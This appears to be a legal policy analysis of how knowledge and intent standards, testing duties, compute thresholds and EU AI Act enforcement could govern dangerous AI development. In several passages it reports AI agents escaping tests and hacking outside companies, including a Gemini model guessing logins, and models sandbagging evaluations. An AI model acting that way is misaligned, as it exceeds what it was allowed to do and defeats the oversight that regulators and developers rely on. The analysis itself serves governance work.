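A simple calculation shows how large the penalty for not testing would have to be. It does not come from any of these papers, and its numbers are invented.

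Suppose releasing a model is worth V to its developer. The model has a dangerous trait with probability p, a test that would reveal the trait costs c, and a developer that knowingly releases a model with the trait pays L in penalties. If developers are liable only for what they know, a developer that doesn't test releases the model and earns V.

A developer that tests pays c. If it finds no trait, it still earns V. If it finds the trait, it can shelve the model and lose V, or release it anyway and lose L, and it will choose the smaller loss, min(V, L). On average it earns

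V − c − p·min(V, L),

which is always less than V. Testing never pays.

Now suppose the law fines a developer F for failing to test and catches it with probability q. Not testing then earns V − qF, so testing pays when

qF > c + p·min(V, L).

With V = 100, L = 500, p = 0.1 and c = 1, the right side is 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. If the regulator catches one offender in five, the fine must exceed 55.

| Change from the basic case | Expected fine (qF) must exceed | What the developer does if it finds the trait |
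|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | Shelves the model |
| Penalty for knowing release rises from 500 to 5,000 | 11 | Shelves the model |
| Penalty for knowing release falls to 50 | 6 | Releases it and pays |
| Developer can remove the trait for 20 | 3 | Removes the trait |
| Test detects the trait only half the time | 6 | Shelves the model |

Once the penalty for knowing release exceeds V, raising it further does nothing to encourage testing, because the developer would already shelve a model it knew to be dangerous. If the penalty is below V, the developer releases the dangerous model and treats the penalty as a business cost. A law therefore needs both a penalty above V for knowing release and a separate penalty for not testing. Better safety techniques that made the dangerous trait cheap to remove would also make testing much more attractive.

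If a frontier developer's release is worth $10 billion and the chance of a dangerous trait is 10%, the expected fine has to exceed $1 billion. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Even if regulators caught every offender, the maximum fine would be enough only for a company with more than about $33 billion in yearly sales.

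As the last row of the table shows, a test that often misses the trait is more attractive to the developer, because it satisfies the duty with less risk of finding it. A test that never finds anything would cost the developer only c. The law therefore has to set standards for the tests as well as require them, and regulators don't always set good ones. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier, and mattress makers to test for 30 minutes of exposure to flame but not for poisonous smoke.

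*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that an advanced model might recognize an evaluation and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Even a good test could then miss a dangerous capability, and the developer would honestly not know about it despite having done what the law required.

Strict liability would make testing worthwhile even without a fine. If the developer had to pay 500 for releasing the trait whether or not it knew, it would earn 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50 on average without testing and 89 with it. This illustrates Shavell's point, but it assumes that the developer can pay. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume in their model that an injurer's wealth exceeds the largest possible damages, and no AI company could pay for a pandemic. They also find that insurance can weaken the incentive to investigate, because it protects people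 who stay ignorant from the costs of turning out to be dangerous.

A court can also treat the developer as knowing what a proper test would have shown. Mukherjee and Chang note that American product liability law charges sellers with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal. This removes the incentive to avoid testing, at least in a civil suit. But it also brings a knowledge standard close to negligence, which would be hard to justify for a crime with a long prison sentence. Texas instead encourages testing by giving a defense to companies that discover a violation that way.

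### Have AI developers avoided tests for legal reasons?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger unless the law requires documentation. It gives the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a flaw without realizing that the email could become evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that commercial competition might lead developers to cut corners on testing. Neither source documents an AI developer cutting or delaying a test for legal reasons.

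The best evidence that developers might avoid testing their models comes from cybersecurity. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies dealing with insured cyberattacks have suppressed investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and there is "no reason to think" AI will be immune. That is plausible, but suppressing an investigation's findings is different from never running a test. Developers also have their own reasons to test, since a dangerous model could harm their reputation or their staff.

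*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. It draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency lowers the liability of responsible developers. This is most convincing under a negligence standard, where a record of good testing helps prove that the developer took care. Under a pure knowledge standard, the same record mostly helps the prosecutor, because it shows what the developer knew about the risks.

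A company that canceled a test on its lawyers' advice probably wouldn't say so publicly, and legal privilege might keep the advice out of court. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that companies don't do this.

### Calling the work research

A developer that does test can argue, often truthfully, that its purpose was safety or defense. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive so they can see whether their monitoring catches it. A ban on training deceptive models would make this a crime unless it had an exception. But any exception gives other developers a reason to describe their own work as safety or defense, much as the United States called its copy of a Soviet germ bomblet protective.

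The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to the Act's preamble (on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the exemptions protect innovation and the freedom of science, and research aimed at a product also qualifies before release.

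The word "sole" narrows the first exemption, Article 2(6), so a company that uses a model both for research and to write its commercial software can't rely on it. In the Texas ban, by contrast, "sole intent" protects a company that had any other aim.

The exemption in Article 2(8) is much more useful to a frontier developer because it depends on timing. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and he considers it an open question whether the Act covers such use. Having staff use a system for their work may count as putting it into service, which would end the exemption. A company has a better case if it only experiments on the model.

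The European Commission's statements are hard to reconcile. Its *Scope and objectives* page places research, development and prototyping before release outside the Act. But the Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run". Perhaps the Commission means that the duties cover the whole life of any model that its developer plans to release. Whether they apply during training would then depend on the developer's intent, and a developer could say it hadn't yet decided whether to release the model.

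It is disputed whether the research exemption covers the tests that led to the 2026 escapes, in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents hacked real companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think it does. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and that formal investigations could open in December or January. Neither developer had planned a test on the companies, so the exception for real-world testing does not clearly settle the dispute.

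Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that escapes raise the question of whether it is enough for a provider to say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether regulators should look at what the provider did to prevent it. Looking at prevention is the better approach for research too. A law could exempt dangerous experiments only if the developer registers them in advance, uses no larger a model than it needs, seals the test environment and lets an outsider check the results. A real safety team should already meet most of these conditions, but a company that falsely labels its work as safety research would find them burdensome. American law treats smallpox similarly, allowing laboratories to hold it only under a health official's authority.

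### Mixed purposes

Most AI work has several purposes, which makes a forbidden one easier to hide. Suppose a company has 90 engineers designing medicines and three making its model better at producing contagious viruses for a foreign buyer. A ban on work whose "sole" purpose is weapons would miss this company, as would a ban on models "primarily" meant for weapons. A ban that applies if any one purpose is forbidden would cover it, however much good the medical work does.

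Patent law offers a different approach for products with several uses. The statute that the Supreme Court discussed in *Global-Tech* penalizes selling a component that the seller knows to be "especially adapted" for infringement, but exempts any staple article "suitable for substantial noninfringing use". Under similar wording, the developer of a general-purpose model would nearly always be safe. Alder might not be if it had fine-tuned a version for the foreign buyer, since that version would have been adapted for the buyer's use.

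Courts can learn more about a developer's intent by examining each step of a project than by examining the project as a whole. They could ask whether the claimed lawful purpose explains each step. A vaccine project might need to predict how a virus will mutate, but it would rarely need to reward a model for making the virus spread faster. This test fails when a step serves lawful and unlawful purposes equally well, as better training in virology would. A court would then need messages or testimony to determine which purpose the developer had.

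### Dividing knowledge

A company can also divide information among its employees so that no one person knows enough to meet the standard. Courts disagree about whether to combine what separate employees know, but this matters most when the information was divided for innocent reasons. If an executive deliberately keeps the testing team away from the release team, prosecutors may not need to combine anyone's knowledge, because an executive who expects bad results and arranges not to receive them already meets both conditions for willful blindness.

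Pentalpha obtained a clean opinion from its lawyer after withholding the crucial fact. The opinion didn't protect the company, and the Court treated the omission as evidence against it. A developer that gave outside testers a weakened version of its model, or hid that it had trained the model on virology data, could expect the same treatment.

Prosecutors would still have to find the executive who arranged the division. A law could avoid this by making one senior person responsible for collecting all the dangerous-capability results and signing a statement before release. Someone who signed without asking for the results could hardly claim that the company's structure had kept the results from them.

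Companies may also route tests through lawyers to keep the results confidential. This can't hide a test report that already exists, and American legal privilege doesn't cover advice sought to commit a crime. A manager who reads a lawyer's report on a model's abilities knows what is in it, but proving that the manager knew is difficult. A law could make this easier by requiring developers to keep test results in a separate record that they can't withhold.

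Similarly, if one subsidiary tests the model and another releases it, the second can claim that it never saw the scores. The November export rule on remote access takes a customer's ultimate parent into account, and an AI law could likewise treat companies under common control as one developer. That approach would be harder to apply to an independent contractor, so the law would also have to require the developer to obtain the contractor's results.

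### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't see who uses them, so if it received a notice letter about a particular user, it would have no account to close. Laws that require the developer to know about a particular recipient, such as the US ban on supporting listed terrorist groups, will rarely apply to it.

Willful blindness doesn't help much here. Publishing is a deliberate action, but the developer has no reason to think any particular user is probably dangerous. Suppose one user in 10 million would try to make a weapon, and 20 million people download the model. There is about an 86% chance that at least one of them would try, even though each person is almost certainly harmless.

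A law that counted this as knowledge would cover almost any popular model, including one that is useless for weapons. It would be better for the law to require that the developer knew what the model could do when it published it. A developer whose tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a virus would then be responsible for publishing it, even if it never learned who its users were. The tests would also have to check how easily users could remove the safeguards, since the developer can't restore them afterward.

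This approach makes the duty to test before release even more important. Publishing weights shouldn't in itself count as a sign of bad faith, since many developers do it so that researchers can study them or small companies can afford to use them.

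## Enforcing such a rule before harm occurs

A duty to test has to apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so it can't depend on what the developer already knows. In some of the seven cases, people must find out about the danger, or officials tell them about it, before harm occurs.

| Case | Mental state | What the person must know or intend | Duty to inquire | Official notice | Heaviest sanction |
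|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export catch-all controls | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability | The buyer's forbidden end use | After a red flag | Notice letter creates the license duty | 20 years in prison, if willful |
| AI chip rules of 2025 and 2026 | The same knowledge standard | A model's military use, or who a data center's customers are | Yes, under the 2026 rule | Notice letters, such as TSMC's | The same, and the Entity List |
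| Biological weapons law (section 175) | Purpose, or knowing possession without justification | What the germs are and what they are for | None | None | Life in prison |
| Terrorist financing law (section 2339B) | Knowledge | Who receives the support | Banks must check customers | Public list of groups | 20 years in prison, or life if someone died |
| Texas AI law | Intent, sometimes "sole intent" | A listed harm, such as encouraging suicide | None | 60 days' notice before a lawsuit | $200,000 per violation, more if it continues |
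| Offenses of building or training AI | Knowledge in Tennessee's original bill; purpose or foreseeability in the EU ban | What the AI is for or will do | None in Tennessee; EU providers need adequate safeguards | None in Tennessee; in the EU, anyone's report of misuse creates a duty to act | 60 years in prison in Tennessee; 7% of turnover in the EU |
| Recklessness bills | Recklessness | Illinois: causing a catastrophe; federal: breaking a ban | Illinois: publish a testing plan to get the shield | None | Illinois: loss of the shield; federal: 20 years in prison |

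Under export control and banking law, firms must ask questions, and officials warn them about particular buyers or groups. Most laws and bills on AI developers apply an intent or knowledge standard without requiring such questions or providing such warnings. In Texas, the attorney general sends a notice only after coming to believe that a violation has occurred.

### The dispute over triggers

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about which trigger could stop dangerous AI in time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernández (2025) criticizes proposals to ban AGI by defining it as whatever could lead to human extinction. A court couldn't be sure that a system met this definition until after the extinction. Hernández would instead use precise thresholds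 and strict liability to ban "precursor" capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers on its own.

A rule that defines AGI by its outcome is hard to enforce before harm occurs, but a rule based on intent or knowledge can apply earlier. Someone who raises money for a bombing commits a crime even if the bomb never goes off. Someone who keeps a toxin for use as a weapon violates 18 U.S.C. § 175 even if he never uses it.

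Hernández also writes that supplying restricted software without a license is an offense under US export law "regardless of intent". This is true of the civil fine for exporting an item on the control list. But the catch-all controls apply only to exporters who know of the forbidden end use, and a prison sentence requires a willful violation. European data protection law, another of the post's examples, doesn't involve strict liability. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that regulators can fine a company under that law only for an intentional or negligent violation.

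Hernández takes nuclear treaties as the main model and credits them with banning concrete things, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. These figures are real, but they aren't bans. International inspectors treat roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb when they plan their checks. Japan lawfully holds tons of it under inspection but may not make a weapon. The missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement, whose members also agreed to withhold any missile, whatever its size, that they judge a buyer intends for weapons of mass destruction. So the nuclear and missile rules use numbers to decide what gets a closer look, but what the material or missile is for also matters.

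Nobody has written comparable numbers for AI capabilities. The federal superintelligence bill lists traits, but one is so broad that it could cover a program that bluffs at poker. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that legislators can do much better soon. They point out that dangerous traits will probably arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also warn that a law triggered by such traits would give developers "quite perverse incentives" not to look for them.

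Hernández was answering a post on the forum LessWrong about a purpose trigger, a ban on research aimed at creating AI more capable in general than humanity. The post noted that courts already judge intentions in murder cases. Evidence of this purpose would be easy to find at first, because OpenAI and some of its rivals openly say that they want to build AGI. But they could stop saying so as soon as the law passed and call their next model a coding assistant.

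The post accepted that people could evade such a ban but argued that it would still slow the research, because researchers generally want to publish and to do work their society approves of. That is plausible for university scientists but less so for companies with billions of dollars at stake. The Soviet Union's biological weapons program also shows that a ban on a purpose does little against a government that works in secret.

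### Regulating companies, or counting compute

In a joint paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Ball joined the White House science office soon after co-writing it, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to spend that much in the current year.

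Proponents of regulating AI companies based on their spending argue that spending is a steadier guide than training compute, which is getting harder to define. For example, a legislature would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute one model uses to generate training data for another. Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any single model, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm or dozens of small models working together.

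Their trigger has its own mental-state element, since the research must have the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving a model broad abilities comparable to a typical person's. The word "foreseeable" would help against a company that renamed its AGI project a coding assistant.

An entity trigger identifies who has to answer questions without establishing that they have done wrong. It also misses small firms. A company could use 10^24 operations to train a model that redesigns viruses while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

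*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the newsletter Transformer, defends compute thresholds as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. It argues that without some threshold, every startup would have to pay for expensive tests on every new model. This is a serious objection to relying on capabilities alone.

Transformer's argument about evasion is less convincing. Transformer says it is hard to imagine a company that would spend hundreds of millions on a model and also lie to the government about it, but Lafarge's executives arranged false invoices to protect an investment of that size.

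Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops in 2023, expected strict rules to push developers into creative accounting of their compute. They compared this to bank customers who split up large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. American law uses a mental-state trigger against those customers: splitting a cash transaction to evade the report is a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. A law on AI could protect its compute threshold the same way.

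### The case for mental-state triggers

A mental-state trigger does not restrict most harmless work. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license even to send a model to a hospital chain, while a catch-all rule would require one only if the sender knew that the hospitals were a front. To keep this advantage, a law has to require knowledge about a particular model or customer, not just general awareness that some users are dangerous.

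The Biological Weapons Convention shows that mental-state triggers also remain applicable as technology changes. A ban on knowingly releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would apply to both a large model and a small one trained to imitate it.

Finally, these triggers tie liability to blame, which matters a lot when the penalty can include prison. Few people would want to jail an engineer because a model turned out to have an ability nobody expected, but many more would support jailing a manager who read a test report showing the danger and released the model anyway.

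### A combined rule

The proposals conflict less if a law uses each trigger for a different purpose. No legislature has passed all of the rule described below, but the export, banking and EU rules contain most of its parts.

1. Developers above a compute or spending threshold register each large training run, carry out tests that the regulator has specified, and report the results. Models trained on biological data have a lower threshold. Intentions don't matter at this stage.
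2. A named executive signs for each result, which fixes what the company knows and when. The regulator can also fix it by sending any company a notice letter about a particular model, customer or project.
3. If a result or a letter identifies a danger listed in the law, the company needs permission for the next step, such as more training, internal use, release or further service to a customer.
4. Anyone below the threshold who is aware of a high probability that their model or service will help cause a listed harm needs the same permission.

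A developer that skipped a test would face a civil fine, even without proof of knowledge. The fine would be large enough to make testing worthwhile. Going ahead without permission after a signed result or a letter would be a crime.

Suppose Cedar, the company that discovers a dangerous ability only by testing, registers a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and tests the model after each tenth of the run. The fourth test shows that the model can guide novices through making a dangerous virus. Cedar's head of research signs to confirm receiving the result on March 3. Cedar has to stop training until officials approve a way to continue, such as removing virology papers from the remaining data.

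If Cedar's compute records show that the run continued until April 14, prosecutors need the signature, the records and proof that Cedar had no permit. They don't have to prove that Cedar wanted the ability or expected an attack. Dogwood, the company that never tests, would owe a fine as soon as it missed its first test.

The delay could be expensive. If Cedar rents 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an idle day costs $2.4 million, though Cedar could use the chips for other work. The rule therefore needs a deadline for officials as well as for companies. The rule might still suit some developers. Soares reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea. A permission rule would let one company stop without worrying that a rival with the same test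 result would carry on.

The rule would work differently for a cloud customer. Suppose a biotechnology startup rents 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train a model that redesigns viruses. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips would perform 10^24 operations in about six days. The startup should register because of the lower threshold for biological data, but the cloud company may not know what kind of data the startup is using.

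Toner and Fist suggested making buyers of very large amounts of computing state how they plan to use it. A false statement would be good evidence later. If a startup's employee then tells officials that the startup is working for a foreign weapons program, the officials can send its cloud company a notice letter. The cloud company would need permission to keep serving the startup, but it wouldn't have to inspect the startup's data or decide whether the officials were right. Officials would also have to write to the other large cloud companies, or the startup could switch to one of them.

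The rule is weakest for models whose developers publish the weights. A developer above the threshold would have to test a model first and get permission to publish it if it had a listed danger. Officials should rarely give permission, since they can't recall copies later. But a model that used only 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold, so nobody would have to test it before publication. If outside researchers found the danger a month later, letters to the developer and the websites hosting the files would stop new downloads, but thousands of people might already have copies. A lower threshold for published models would catch more of these cases, though small developers would have to pay for tests.

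### What the EU can already do

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already issues notice letters and licenses, but only for exports and related activities. No American agency has similar power over domestic AI training. The European Union is closer to the combined rule.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. *Article 92* of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model when a company's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for the model's weights and for all the access the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for a company to learn the tests and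 train its next model to pass them.

The European Commission's *Article 93* text lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Ignoring such a request is a separate ground for a fine, so the request works much like a notice letter. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, said the Commission might restrict a model "in extreme cases" (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

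Hernández expected the Act's bans to take effect only after a company had deployed a system and its harm had become measurable. For general-purpose models, the urgent measures can come earlier. But the post is right that the Act doesn't stop companies from developing dangerous systems in-house. These provisions don't require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. The Commission could perhaps demand safeguards for an unreleased model, but only after an evaluation had raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

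The fines also depend on a mental state. *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission fine a provider that broke the rules "intentionally or negligently" up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore assigns the heaviest duties based on compute, but it can fine only developers who are at fault. Negligence is a sensible standard for a fine because it is much easier to prove than knowledge.

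Staffing is a bigger problem than legal power. Before the powers of the European Commission's AI Office took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Anthropic's July review of its own security tests covered 141,006 runs, which would be about 3,500 for each of those 40 people.

The Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help spot models evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and it held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it must consider whether they have worked under contract for any AI provider in the past year. This check helps protect their independence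 but may rule out some of the people who know frontier models best.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had sent its first requests for information by early September, to developers it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organizations. Constantin writes that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU. On December 6, Stanciuc quoted a spokesperson saying the Commission was "currently assessing the replies".

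The replies could be useful even if no fine follows, because they put on record what each company knew about its test environments. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer alone. Other developers have reason to watch the outcome. Soares reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing login details.

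Whether the Act covers the escapes is still unsettled, partly because of its exemption for research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly supports this. It treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal uses, but the exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. This would help the Commission more if the agents were doing everyday work for the company than if they were only taking a test.

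Reporting duties have a similar gap. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required the Hugging Face breach to be reported, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

### Vagueness, free speech and jurisdiction

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Requiring intent can reduce this vagueness, especially by giving people fair notice. The Supreme Court made this point in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), when it upheld a village rule requiring businesses to have a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs.

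An intent requirement can't fix a law that doesn't define the harm, such as a ban on "deception". Under the combined rule, a company that has received a notice letter knows exactly which model or customer the letter concerns. The fourth step is more open to challenge because a small developer has to judge for itself whether its model is likely to help cause a listed harm. The regulator could reduce this problem by answering developers' questions in writing.

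Requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights raises a free speech problem. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to post an encryption program online, and the government told him he needed an export license. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, partly because it lacked firm deadlines and court review. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules and no final ruling followed.

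The free speech argument is weaker for model weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code. It is weaker still for training, which doesn't publish anything. Even so, a careful legislature would give officials a short deadline and let developers appeal to a court.

Companies might also challenge the reporting duty as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A test score is more factual than such a definition, so a duty to report it should be easier to defend.

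Jurisdiction is the hardest of the three objections to answer. According to the European Commission, the EU's rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A developer can avoid them by keeping its model off that market. An American rule could follow US citizens and companies abroad, as export controls do, but it wouldn't cover a foreign company that trained a model at home with its own staff.

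Proof of what a developer knew is especially hard to get abroad, because the emails and witnesses are in a country that may refuse to help. A compute threshold is easier to check from outside the country, since few companies make the chips for a frontier training run. Where a regulator can't reach the developer, it may still be able to send a notice letter to a supplier, such as the firm that services the chips.
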